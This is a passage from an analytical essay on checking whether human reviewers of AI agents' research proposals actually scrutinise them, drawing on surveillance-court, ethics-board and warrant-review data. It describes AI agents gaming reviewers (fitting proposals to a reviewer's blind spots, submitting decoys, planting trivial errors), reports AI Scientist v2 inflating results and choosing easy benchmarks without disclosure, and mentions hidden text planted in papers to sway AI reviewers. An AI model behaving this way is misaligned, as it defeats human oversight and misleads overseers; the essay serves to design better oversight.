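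Clarke argues that such a process would produce near-total approval even with careful judges. Applications take time and put an agency's reputation at risk, so agencies have little reason to file requests that will be rejected. Agencies that have filed tens of thousands of applications know what the court accepts, and when they are unsure, the judge tells them in advance. Clarke finds similarly high approval rates in other courts that hear only the government's side. Between 1968 and 2012, judges approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests for criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for searches with delayed notice to the target.

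Clarke accepts as credible the objection that all these courts are rubber stamps, but says it would then apply to one-sided hearings in general. His comparison shows that an approval rate near 100 percent is compatible with careful review. It gives no evidence that the judges were careful, because the rate would be much the same if agencies had learned that the court approves anything.

The figures also depend heavily on what people count. A 2015 law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to report how many requests the surveillance court granted, modified or denied. According to the Justice Department, the office counts proposed applications, whereas the department's older series counts final ones. ZDNet's *In Trump's first year, FISA court denied record number of surveillance orders* (2018) reports 1,614 applications for 2017, of which the court granted 1,147 in full, modified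 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. Those 26 denials are more than twice the 11 in the court's first 33 years, but some of the increase probably comes from the new way of counting. The court modified 24.2 percent of the applications, almost the same as Walton's figure.

The 2017 report also gives some evidence of how hints from the court affect what the government submits. In three cases, the court told the government that it was considering bringing in an independent adviser on a new or significant legal question, and the government then withdrew or changed the application.

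A court that changes a quarter of the applications it reviews may still miss serious errors. The Western Journal's *DOJ Reportedly Appealing Ruling That Limits Feds' Ability* (2026) reports that in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found significant inaccuracies in applications to monitor an adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved four orders, and the department later conceded that two were invalid. Like a judge reading an application, a reviewer can read an AI's research plan closely and still miss a false statement if nothing else in the file contradicts it.

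### What ethics boards refuse and what they change

Ethics boards review research plans, so their rejection and modification rates are a closer comparison for the review of AI proposals. But their main job is to protect research participants, and many leave it to others to decide whether the research is worth doing.

| | Refused | Returned or changed | Approved as submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee in La Rioja, Spain, at first review | 7% | 48% | 45% |
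| Israeli military board, 2013–2015 | 6% | 41% | 51% |
| US teaching hospital, study from 1984 | 0% | 72% | 28% |
| US surveillance court, 2017 | 2% | 27% | 71% |

*Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications* (Mirpuri, García-Álvarez and colleagues, 2022) covers 125 applications to a Spanish committee. The committee approved 56 at first review, approved 60 after at least one more review, and rejected nine. It could therefore truthfully report an approval rate of 45 percent, counting only approvals at first review, or 93 percent, counting all approvals.

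Applicants who led a research group or department had about 17 times the odds of approval at first review, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the methods and consent procedures. Senior applicants may write better proposals in ways the study didn't capture, or the committee may trust them more, in which case the outcome depends partly on something other than the proposal's content. Reviewers could similarly be more lenient with an AI system that has a good reputation.

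The Israeli military's board considered 329 proposals. It rejected 19, found that eight didn't need its approval, and authorised the other 302 after requiring revisions to 134 of them. Before proposals reached the board, advisers had helped the researchers prepare them and had turned away 13 as unsuitable. The advisers had also discussed about 250 other ideas that never became formal proposals. If even a tenth of those ideas were dropped because an adviser pointed out a serious problem, the advisers stopped more bad plans than the board did.

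The US hospital board disapproved none of 168 new plans in a year, according to a summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*. It approved 64 percent with comments, though some of those comments may not have led to changes, and deferred 13 plans. Researchers successfully resubmitted nine of the deferred plans and dropped the other four. Counting the dropped plans as rejections would raise the rejection rate from zero to 2.4 percent.

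Some current reports don't include enough information for even that calculation. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, sorts applications mainly by type of review and lists 3 percent as withdrawn, with no category for rejection. Skidmore College's *Annual Report for the Institutional Review Board* similarly accounts for all 69 of the year's new plans, listing five as withdrawn. Researchers may have withdrawn these because a reviewer objected, or because they ran out of time. An organisation that wants to interpret its own rates should record the reason for every withdrawal.

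### Coast IRB's record

*An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* (Meier, 2009) reported that Coast IRB, the company whose board approved the GAO's fictitious surgical device, had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and rejected only one. However, in the hearing transcript, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2012), Representative Edward Markey said, based on the company's documents, that Coast had approved all 356 and that a single member had once voted against. With seven members voting each time, that was one dissent in 2,492 votes. The newspaper may have mistaken the dissenting vote for a rejection.

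Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, disputed the count. He said the company had approved more studies than that, and that Markey might be looking at figures from its internal audits. He added that some of those audits had overturned earlier approvals. He had also told the hearing that he believed Coast had declined some proposals, but he didn't know how many.

If Markey's count is right, Coast approved all 356 plans it reviewed in five years. A board that rejected plans as rarely as judges reject criminal wiretaps would have about a 78 percent chance of doing the same, so the record is not strong evidence that Coast was more lenient than those judges. The count also leaves out how many plans the board changed before approving them.

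The individual votes are more informative than the decisions. The hospital board in the 1984 study was unanimous in 97 percent of cases, so its members disagreed about ten times as often as Coast's. When seven people almost never disagree over 356 plans, they may all be following one reviewer's recommendation. According to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, this happened with the fictitious device. The head of Coast's board had relied on the main reviewer and voted without reading the whole plan. A doctor on the board had asked whether the FDA had really cleared the product, but wrote to colleagues that a lack of approval "won't affect my recommendation". In effect, he was saying his review would fail the counterfactual test for that flaw.

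Soon after the hearing, the FDA sent Coast a warning letter listing five serious violations, and the company announced it was closing, according to CenterWatch's *Coast IRB to Close in Wake of GAO Investigation*.

### Why an approval rate rises

Clarke's explanation assumes that applicants lose a lot when an application fails. An AI agent may lose almost nothing, so it has less reason to hold back a weak plan. Brandenburg, Thorning and Ruthenberg (2021), in *What are the most common reasons for return of ethics submissions?*, say that in their experience human researchers sometimes submit rough drafts early and expect the committee to find the errors. If AI agents submit more weak plans, the approval rate could fall.

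But an agent can also learn what reviewers approve, probably much faster than government lawyers did. Developers could train it on reviewer A's 2,000 decisions or include some of them in its prompt. The agent could then write ten versions of a plan and submit the one most like A's past approvals. This would improve its proposals wherever A's judgement is good. However, A approved 30 flawed plans, and the agent would learn from those too, even if nobody intended to deceive A.

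Suppose A reviews 1,000 proposals, 200 of them flawed, and approves 82 percent. A year later, A reviews another 1,000 and approves almost 92 percent. The made-up figures below show three ways this could happen, all with the same approval rate.

| | Flawed proposals | Hit rate | Flawed proposals approved | Hit rate on seeds with familiar flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 70% | 60 | 70% |
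| The proposals are better | 50 | 70% | 15 | 70% |
| The proposals fit A's habits | 200 | 21% | about 158 | 70% |
| A is tired and approves 54% unread | 200 | 32% | about 136 | 32% |

If the agent has adapted to A's habits, its flaws are now mostly of kinds that A doesn't look for. A still catches the familiar kinds, so seeds based on them would not reveal the problem. The organisation also needs deep audits of approved proposals, which would find serious flaws in about 2 percent of approvals if the proposals have improved, but in roughly 15 to 17 percent in the other two cases. Once audits have shown that many flaws are getting through, the organisation can use the seeds to tell whether A is tired or the agent has found A's blind spots. In practice all three causes may operate at once, and the results will be less clear.

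The organisation can also mix in first-year proposals that A has never seen. If A now approves more of them than other reviewers did at the time, after allowing for A's usual leniency, A has probably changed. To test whether the agent is fitting proposals to A's habits, the organisation can send a random sample to a second panel whose decisions the agent never sees. Proposals that succeeded because of A's habits should do worse there, unless the panel has the same habits. Finally, the organisation should keep the drafts that the agent discarded. If these were sound but unusual, the agent has been narrowing the range of proposals people can approve, which A's approval rate would not show.

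### Coding changes by their consequences

A modification rate is meaningful only if someone separates important changes from trivial ones. In the Australian audit by Brandenburg and colleagues, the ethics committee sent back all 24 submissions, with 355 requests in total. Of these, 23 percent concerned administrative matters such as missing documents, typing errors and incorrect footers, and 18 percent concerned the information and consent form. Only 6 percent concerned research design, and six requests concerned the background, aims or hypotheses. The audit was meant to cover about 100 submissions, but management withdrew its support, so these shares are rough.

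Brandenburg and colleagues also sorted the requests by purpose. Corrections and specific demands made up 44 percent, requests for information or clarification 42 percent, and concerns without a suggested change 14 percent. These categories describe what the committee asked for. To judge whether review was substantive, an organisation needs to know what the researchers then did differently, and could use five codes:

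| Code | What changes | Example | Substantive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The text, with no effect on the work | The team corrects a footer | No |
| Reporting | What the team explains, records or publishes | The team explains how it chose the sample size | Usually not |
| Method | How the team tests its hypothesis | The team adds a control group | Yes |
| Aim | The question or purpose | The team studies drug resistance instead of vaccines | Yes |
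| Scope | Size, duration, participants, data or permissions | An agent loses access to monitoring software | Yes |

Two coders, who don't know who reviewed the proposal, compare the submitted version with the approved one and write down what the team would now do differently. If the answer is nothing, the change was to wording or reporting. Each proposal gets the code of its most consequential change, so that fourteen corrected typing errors don't outweigh one added control group. The rate is then:

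substantive modification rate = proposals whose method, aim or scope changed because of the review / all proposals reviewed

A request's topic is a poor guide to how it should be coded. In the Australian audit, most of the common requests about design were for missing details, such as the current standard practice. These count as reporting unless the answer leads the team to change its plan. But 21 of the administrative requests were for missing documents, such as consent forms and data-collection tools, and a committee can't review a plan properly without them.

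Older US research suggests that ethics boards could have a high modification rate and still miss most of the flaws that would worry a research funder. In a 1978 study that the National Academies summarise, boards asked for changes or more information in about half of all projects, and the largest share of the changes concerned consent. Yet the revised consent forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. In a 1982 study, 22 boards reviewed the same three plans, which had serious ethical problems, design flaws and incomplete consent forms. The boards objected to the forms fairly consistently, but a substantial number approved the flawed designs. One board's chair said that judging scientific design wasn't the boards' job.

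The 1978 study also found that 14 percent of the boards modified every project. Modifying every project isn't necessarily better than approving every project. If a board asks all applicants to simplify the consent form, even those who have already done so, its requests don't depend on what the proposal contains.

Coders should also check whether a change was binding and took effect. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the surveillance court ordered the government to rebuild filters used to search Americans' communications, but authorised another year of collection. A simple count would record this as an approval, although the order reduced what analysts could do. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing, so a coder couldn't yet say whether the change would last.

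### Quotas, token edits and decoys

An organisation worried about rubber-stamping might require its reviewers to reject at least 10 percent of proposals. A reviewer could meet this quota by rejecting proposals at random, without reading them. If only 20 of 2,000 proposals are flawed, a perfect reviewer would have to reject 180 sound ones to meet it.

A limited budget has the same effect. At the Coast hearing, Jerry Menikoff, then head of the federal office that protects research participants, said that barely 20 percent of studies that sought federal funding received it. A funder in that position would reject four out of five proposals even if it chose at random. High rejection rates at grant agencies are therefore poor evidence of scrutiny, and an AI laboratory with plenty of computing power shouldn't treat them as a target.

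Targets for modification are even easier to meet, because a reviewer can ask every applicant for a clearer title. Coding by consequence would exclude that edit, but the reviewer could then ask for 510 test questions instead of 500, which is technically a change of method. Coders can deal with this by asking whether the original version had a problem serious enough for the approving body to stop the proposal. Without a target, reviewers may have an incentive to request fewer changes. In the 1978 study, people tended to view boards less favourably if the boards asked for more information or changes. People waiting for an AI agent's results might also resent a reviewer's requests, even though the agent won't.

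Proposers can manipulate the figures too. An agent could include an obvious budget mistake for the reviewer to correct, hoping the reviewer will then feel the job is done. It could also submit decoys, meaning weak proposals meant to be rejected. Suppose an agent adds 200 absurd proposals to the 2,000 in the running example, and reviewer C, who used to approve everything, rejects all 200 after a glance at their titles. C's stop rate rises from zero to 9 percent, which is higher than A's. If the decoys count as flawed proposals, C's hit rate is 67 percent with no false alarms, even though C still approves all 100 of the original flawed proposals. Even if the agent had no such plan, a laboratory that wanted to look well supervised could ask for decoys.

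The organisation should guard against decoys by calculating hit rates only from seeds that neither the proposer nor the reviewer's managers wrote. It can also limit how many proposals an agent may submit each month, so that every decoy takes the place of a plan the agent wants approved. But a limit also encourages the agent to hold back proposals the reviewers might refuse, as the government's lawyers do at the surveillance court. The approval rate may then rise without any change in how well people review.

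## Time spent and material consulted

A review log automatically records what a reviewer does between opening a proposal and deciding on it. It can help distinguish a careful reviewer from a tired one who approves half of all proposals without reading them. The two can have the same approval rate if the careful reviewer receives better proposals.

### What a review log can record

| Entry in the log | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
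|---|---|---|
| Opening and decision times | The longest time the reviewer can have spent with the file open | Whether the reviewer was at the desk |
| Scrolling, typing and mouse movements | Roughly how long the reviewer was active | Whether the reviewer was reading |
| Sections reached | Which pages never appeared on the screen | Whether the reviewer read the others |
| Sources and code opened | Which files the reviewer did not check | Whether the reviewer already knew them |
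| Searches | What the reviewer tried to verify | Searches on another device |
| Questions and comments | Whether they concern this particular plan | Who or what wrote them |

Elapsed time runs from opening the proposal to deciding on it. Active time leaves out periods without on-screen activity, for instance every pause longer than two minutes. If a reviewer opens a proposal at 10:00, reads for nine minutes, goes to a meeting and approves it on returning at 10:47, the elapsed time is 47 minutes and the active time is nine. Elapsed time greatly overstates the time spent reviewing here, but active time can understate it, because a reviewer may think about a difficult equation for five minutes without touching the mouse. It is best to report both, although neither is accurate for a reviewer who reads a printed copy.

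The searches a reviewer ran and the sources they opened can be important evidence of whether the review was substantive. One ethics board approved a fictitious device without checking a public database, and a log of its review would have shown no search of that database.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

The best model for studying review time is how judges review applications for search warrants. Police in the United States often need a judge's approval to search a home or a phone. An officer writes an affidavit, a sworn statement of the reasons for the search, and the judge decides whether there is a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. As with many research proposals, one person decides, often in a hurry, on a written request from someone who wants it approved.

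In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed 33,465 applications that police filed through Utah's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them. The system recorded, to the second, when the officer submitted each application, when the judge first opened it, when the judge decided and when the officer served the warrant. Without the opening time, an application that waited two hours in a queue would look like one that a judge had studied for two hours. As far as the researchers know, only Utah records the opening time.

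Judges approved over 93 percent of the applications on first submission and over 98 percent eventually. The times below are in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest tenth took at most | Median | Slowest quarter took at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
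| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

The median review took about three minutes, and more than one in ten took a minute or less. These times include the clicks needed to issue the warrant. Half of the approved affidavits were longer than 979 words. A judge reading at 650 words a minute, roughly the speed at which people can scan a text for particular words, would get through about 620 words in 57 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved.

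If judges read everything, longer warrant applications should take them longer to review. But the correlation between length and time was only 0.069, which means that differences in length accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in time (0.069² ≈ 0.005). The relationship was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the warrants and judges.

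Judges and lawyers who saw the early results offered several explanations for the short review times. Applications for blood tests of suspected drunk drivers follow a template and are urgent, because the body breaks down the alcohol. Other applications contain standard passages, nearly repeat an earlier affidavit, or are resubmitted with a correction after a denial. The researchers examined each explanation and found that the times changed somewhat but the overall pattern did not. Fast review also does not seem limited to Utah or to electronic systems. The researchers summarise a 1985 study in which observers attended 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median time of two minutes and twelve seconds.

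Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. In principle, approvals should take longer, since a judge can deny an application on reaching the first fatal gap but has to read all of it before approving. The pattern suggests that judges expected to approve and slowed down when something looked wrong. This is some evidence against pure rubber-stamping, although judges also had to give a reason for each denial, which takes time.

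The researchers could get the text of approved applications only, so they couldn't compare the length of approved and denied ones. They also had no baseline for how long a proper review takes or how many applications deserved approval. The logged time is the most a judge can have spent reviewing an application, because the judge may have been doing something else while it was open. That makes the very short reviews more worrying and the long ones harder to interpret. Some judges said the software had kicked them out in the middle of a review. The researchers found no sign that this restarted the timer, but they acknowledge that their data might not have shown it.

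According to the study's appendix, de Figueiredo and colleagues also examined a random sample of 231 warrant files and another 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. Some of the approved warrants were unconstitutionally vague, lacked corroboration or contained errors that the judge had missed. These examples show that review sometimes failed, but they don't establish the judges' hit rate.

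Research proposals vary more than warrant applications, and their reviewers usually have to decide more than whether one legal standard is met. Approving a long research plan in three minutes would therefore be harder to defend than approving a warrant that quickly.

### Minimum reading time and the length slope

The Utah data suggest two methods that an organisation could use on its own logs. The simpler one compares the time a reviewer took with the time needed to read the text once:

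minimum reading time = number of words / reading speed

Adults read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to an analysis of 190 studies that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite. Experts may read faster, so it is fairer to calculate a second, very generous minimum reading time at 650 words a minute.

| Document | At 238 words a minute | At 650 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of 280 words | 1:11 | 0:26 |
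| Warrant application of 979 words | 4:07 | 1:30 |
| Proposal of 4,500 words | 18:54 | 6:55 |

A reviewer who approves the 4,500-word proposal after four minutes has almost certainly not read all of it, unless they had seen it elsewhere first. A reviewer who takes twelve minutes may have skimmed it or may read fast. Neither minimum includes time for checking a source or thinking about the method, so exceeding either one doesn't show that the review was good. The test is nearly useless for very short proposals like those in *TASTE*, because almost any review lasts more than 71 seconds.

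The other method measures how much longer a reviewer spends on longer proposals, by fitting a line to many reviews:

time = a + b × length

Here a is the fixed time for opening the file and recording a decision, and b is the slope. A reviewer who reads 238 words a minute takes about 25 seconds longer for every extra 100 words, and one who reads 650 takes about 9 seconds longer. The slope is close to zero for a reviewer who approves everything unread. It would also be close to zero for one who leaves every file open for twenty minutes, which is long enough to pass the minimum for a 4,500-word proposal.

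A few applications left open and forgotten can badly distort this calculation. In Utah, one application stayed open for about four months before the judge denied it, and the average review lasted almost 23 minutes, although the median was three. The researchers removed only the 17 reviews longer than 60 hours, so idle time may explain part of the weak correlation. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because a plot limited to reviews of up to ten minutes also showed no strong pattern.

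The median times for different types of crime, which the appendix lists, are more favourable to the judges.

| Type of crime | Median length in words | Median time to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 663 | 1:59 |
| Drugs | 1,161 | 3:12 |
| Property | 1,198 | 3:35 |
| Violent | 1,255 | 3:35 |
| Vice and morals | 1,392 | 3:51 |

Between the top and bottom rows, time rises by about 15 seconds for every extra 100 words, equivalent to reading at about 390 words a minute. So judges spent longer on the types of case that come with longer applications. They may have been responding to the complexity of these cases rather than their length, and they could still have skimmed many individual affidavits.

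An organisation should group proposals by length and use the median review time in each group to calculate how steeply review time rises with length. It should also repeat the calculation with a measure of complexity, such as the number of datasets, sources or permissions in the plan. Length alone is a poor guide when an AI system writes the proposals, because the system can easily add ten pages of padding. The padding raises the minimum reading time and leaves the reviewer less attention for the important parts.

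### Flaws outside the document

Some flaws are visible only in the records behind a document. In the final version of the audit by Luo and colleagues, published in October 2026, the AI auditor classified finished research as flawed or clean with 53.7 percent accuracy when it had only the manuscript, and 81.5 percent when it also had the logs, code and intermediate results. Half of the projects were flawed, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Both accuracy figures are higher than in the preprint, and they cover an additional type of flaw, undisclosed changes to the data.

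The auditor in the preprint by Luo and colleagues was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It worked from hand-written rules on what to look for in each type of flaw, and the researchers caution against treating it as a general-purpose auditor. They also planted all the examples of leaked test data and misused metrics, and some of the altered data. Human reviewers might gain less from the records, because few people have time to read thousands of lines of logs, but they might notice problems the rules don't cover.

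In the preprint, the records made the auditor better at telling flawed projects from clean ones. Its hit rate rose from 47 to 78 percent and its false-alarm rate fell from 44 to 30 percent, which raised d′ from about 0.1 to 1.3. Still, an auditor that objects to 30 percent of clean projects would be a burden in an organisation where serious flaws are rare.

In one of the experiments, Luo and colleagues secretly gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples the wrong label, so a legitimate method should have scored no more than about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2, one of the two systems they tested, reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A careful reader might distrust a perfect score but would need the code to find the reason for it.

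The same system did something similar when it was only planning research. The researchers asked it for ideas that would each use four of 20 available test datasets. When the instructions included the best existing score on each dataset, 47 percent of the datasets it chose came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the share was 18 percent. A plan that lists four datasets looks reasonable to a reviewer who doesn't know about the other 16, so reviewers need the full list and the scores the system saw to judge the choice.

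An organisation can measure whether reviewers use such material. Before the review, somebody other than the reviewer lists the items on which the decision depends, such as the main cited result, the pilot data and the script that sets an agent's permissions. Then:

coverage = listed items opened before the decision / listed items

Coverage limits how many flaws a reviewer can recognise. If a reviewer opens the permissions script in 40 percent of proposals, they can spot at most 40 percent of the hazards visible only in that script, however competent they are. They may still stop a few of the other proposals for unrelated reasons.

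### Fast experts and slow confusion

A short review can be a good one. People read a type of document faster once they are familiar with it, and lawyers tend to skip irrelevant passages and reread difficult ones. A statistician might need only thirty seconds to reject a drug trial plan because it has no control group. Fast approvals deserve more suspicion than fast rejections, because a reviewer may need to find only one fatal flaw to reject a plan but has to be satisfied with all of it to approve. It therefore makes sense to apply the minimum reading time only to approvals. There are also limits to how much expertise can speed up a review, since in the reading research that de Figueiredo and colleagues summarise, people who read faster understood less, even when they were only skimming.

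A review can take a long time and still be poor. A reviewer who doesn't understand a method may read the section four times and approve it anyway, leaving a log that looks like a thorough check. The *BMJ*'s volunteer reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper and still missed most of the planted errors. In Utah, some judges took seven times as long as colleagues in the same district, but the timestamps can't show which of them reviewed better.

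Comparing quiet days with busy ones can help separate expertise from overload. An expert should be fast even when the queue is short, whereas an overloaded reviewer's time and coverage should fall as the queue grows. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models reviewers who choose between careful checking and quick signs of quality, such as polished presentation. In the model, reviewers take the shortcut when the time it saves, multiplied by their workload, outweighs their personal benefit from being accurate plus any downside of the shortcut. The model suggests this comparison, but its numbers are illustrative, so it is not evidence that real reviewers behave this way.

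A log cannot show how much thought a reviewer gave a proposal. The reviewer may have discussed the plan with a colleague or considered it overnight, then reopened the file for one minute to approve it. Before acting on a suspicious log, the organisation should ask the reviewer how they reached the decision and ask a couple of specific questions about the plan, such as which patients would be in the comparison group.

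### Idle windows and AI-written reviews

If an organisation requires reviewers to spend at least 19 minutes on a proposal, they can leave the file open and do something else. Many reviews would then last just over 19 minutes, and the slope would be close to zero. Reviewers can also open every source without reading any of them, although opening six papers within ten seconds would reveal this. A small script that scrolls through each file at a plausible speed would be much harder to detect. Reviewers have less reason to fake activity if nobody's pay or promotion depends on the log.

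Reviewers can also let an AI model write the review, and evidence from machine-learning conferences suggests that many do. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2026, which received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. Some reviewers had to work without AI. Others could use it to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

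To enforce the ban, the organisers hid text in each paper's PDF that only a machine would normally read. It instructed any AI model given the file to include two particular phrases in its output, drawn at random from a list of about 170,000. Software then searched the reviews for those phrases, and people checked every match. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among roughly 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of those papers as a penalty.

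Other methods suggest that far more reviewers broke the ban.

| Method, applied to reviewers under the ban | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | About 1.5% of reviews contained them |
| Pangram, software that detects AI-written text | 47.8% of reviews classed as AI-written or mixed |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using AI |

The hidden phrases catch only people who upload the file and copy the output without noticing anything odd. Pangram's figure probably overstates how many reviews were AI-written, because detectors often misclassify text that a person wrote and an AI model polished. At a conference of this size, a detector that was wrong about 1 percent of honest reviews could lead to around 500 false accusations. The survey excluded reviewers whom the organisers had already caught, and relied on volunteers to tell the truth. The true rate is unknown, but it is very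 likely well above 1.5 percent.

A log wouldn't necessarily expose these reviewers, since they can leave a proposal open for twenty minutes while an AI model writes the comments. Long, polished comments are weak evidence of effort too. At ICML, the senior reviewers who rated the reviews tended to prefer longer ones. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment at another conference in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded without adding useful information.

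The choice of policy had almost no effect on the acceptance rate. Among papers randomly assigned to a policy, the conference accepted 27.0 percent under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser rule. This doesn't show that AI-written reviews are as good as human ones, because reviewers in both groups broke the rules and the experiment didn't test whether their judgements were correct.

An organisation could hide phrases in its own proposals, different in each reviewer's copy. But a proposer can hide text too. Luo and colleagues point out that researchers have hidden messages in papers to win over AI reviewers, often successfully. A reviewer who pastes an AI-written proposal into an AI model may therefore receive a verdict the proposer dictated. The organisation should remove any hidden text from a proposal before adding its own.

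### Reviewers who know about the log

A log detailed enough to measure active reading also records when reviewers take breaks, how slowly they read and what they have to look up. A reviewer who has dyslexia or is reading in a second language may look inefficient. One who worries about appearing ignorant may avoid looking up a basic term, so logging can discourage the checking it is meant to record.

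There seems to be no direct test of how logging affects people who review research proposals, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Journal reviewers in Godlee's trial found about as many weaknesses whether or not they knew they were in a study. At ICML, however, rules on AI use changed how reviewers worked. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classed 48 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the looser rule, though the two groups gave nearly identical scores. Logging might similarly change reviewers' habits without improving their decisions.

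An organisation can test whether examining reviewers' times improves their reviews by giving them proposals with planted flaws. It tells all reviewers that the system keeps a log, but tells only a randomly chosen half that someone will examine their individual times. If that half spends five minutes longer on each proposal than the other half but catches no more of the planted flaws, the scrutiny has only made reviews slower.

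Recording which files a reviewer opened intrudes on privacy much less than recording every keystroke, and is enough to calculate coverage. Reviewers should be able to see and correct their own logs, for instance by noting that they read a printed copy. De Figueiredo and colleagues kept individual judges anonymous. They also warned against blaming the results on poor judging, since judges reviewed warrants alongside many other urgent duties, often at night.

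If a reviewer approves a 4,500-word plan after forty seconds, and neither the log nor the reviewer's explanation shows that they read it at another time, the organisation can treat the approval as nominal and send the plan to someone else before work begins. The organisation can't tell whether a reviewer would have stopped a flawed version of the plan, even if they spent forty minutes on it and opened every source.

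## Agreement with independent deep audits

A review log records what a reviewer did with a proposal, but not whether the decision was right. An organisation can check some of the decisions by commissioning deep audits from independent experts. Unlike seeded proposals, audited proposals contain only the flaws that their proposers introduced, but nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the auditors can be wrong too. There seems to be no published audit of human decisions on AI-written proposals, and most of the evidence comes from conferences and funders that sent the same work to several reviewers.

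### Drawing the sample and hiding the decision

After the reviewer's decisions are final, the organisation draws a random sample from both the approved and the stopped proposals. It should sample high-stakes proposals at a higher rate, such as those that are expensive or give an agent new permissions, because a mistake there does more harm. But every proposal needs some chance of selection, or reviewers could safely neglect the kinds that nobody audits.

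The auditors get the version the reviewer first saw. Suppose the reviewer sent back a drug trial because it had no control group, and the team added one. Auditors who saw only the corrected plan would find nothing wrong with it, and the reviewer's good decision would look like a false alarm. The organisation also hides the decision, the reviewer's comments and any sign of whether the project went ahead. Hiding these is easiest in the first few weeks, before anyone has heard about results.

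Two auditors then work separately. They open the cited sources, read the code, check the costs and run a small pilot of the experiment, on an isolated computer if it could do harm. Each decides whether the proposal has a flaw serious enough that the approving body would have stopped it. A third expert settles any disagreement, but the organisation keeps both original answers because they show how much disagreement is normal. Any flaw visible only in files the reviewer never received should count against the process rather than the reviewer.

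Because the sample contains too many proposals of some kinds, the organisation has to weight the results:

weight = proposals in the group / audited proposals in the group

Suppose auditors examine 200 of reviewer A's 1,835 approvals and 100 of A's 165 stops, and find 3 flawed proposals among the approvals and 42 among the stops. Without weights, A seems to have stopped 42 of 45 flawed proposals, or 93 percent. But each audited approval represents about 9.2 proposals, and each audited stop only 1.65. Weighting the counts accordingly gives about 28 flawed proposals among all the approvals and 69 among all the stops, for a hit rate of about 72 percent, close to the true 70. The estimate is still rough, because 3 flawed proposals out of 200 are compatible with a true share between 0.5 and 4.3 percent, and that uncertainty alone would allow a hit rate from about 47 to 88 percent.

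### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest way to report an audit is the share of decisions on which the reviewer and the auditors agree. If a perfect auditor examined all 2,000 proposals in the running example, reviewer A would agree with the auditor on 1,875 of them, or 93.75 percent. Reviewer C, who approves everything, would agree on 95 percent.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

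κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two people would agree if each kept their own stop rate but picked at random which proposals to stop. A stops 8.25 percent of proposals and the auditor stops 5 percent. By chance they would both stop a proposal 0.4 percent of the time (0.0825 × 0.05) and both approve it 87.2 percent of the time (0.9175 × 0.95), so the expected agreement is 87.6 percent.

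| Reviewer | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.75% | 87.6% | 0.50 |
| B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 0 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so kappa correctly separates A from the two nominal reviewers.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common flaws are. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, A's kappa would be 0.65 if half of all proposals were flawed and 0.20 if 1 percent were. An organisation should therefore compare kappas only between reviewers who receive similar proposals.

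In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 85.8 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.28 because most criticisms were judged correct, which made chance agreement high. The researchers preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.82.

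AC1 makes sense for checking whether annotators' labels are consistent, but it would be a poor choice for an audit because its estimate of chance agreement is very low when one answer is much more common than the other. In the running example, it would give reviewer A 0.93, the random reviewer B 0.86 and reviewer C 0.95, so C, who never opens a file, would rank first again.

### How many audits it takes

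When flaws are rare, even very different reviewers produce similar approvals. Of A's 1,835 approvals, 30 are flawed, or 1.6 percent. Of C's 2,000, 100 are flawed, or 5 percent. Auditing 100 approvals from each would turn up about two flawed proposals from A and five from C, a difference that could easily be luck. The number of approvals to audit from each reviewer is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

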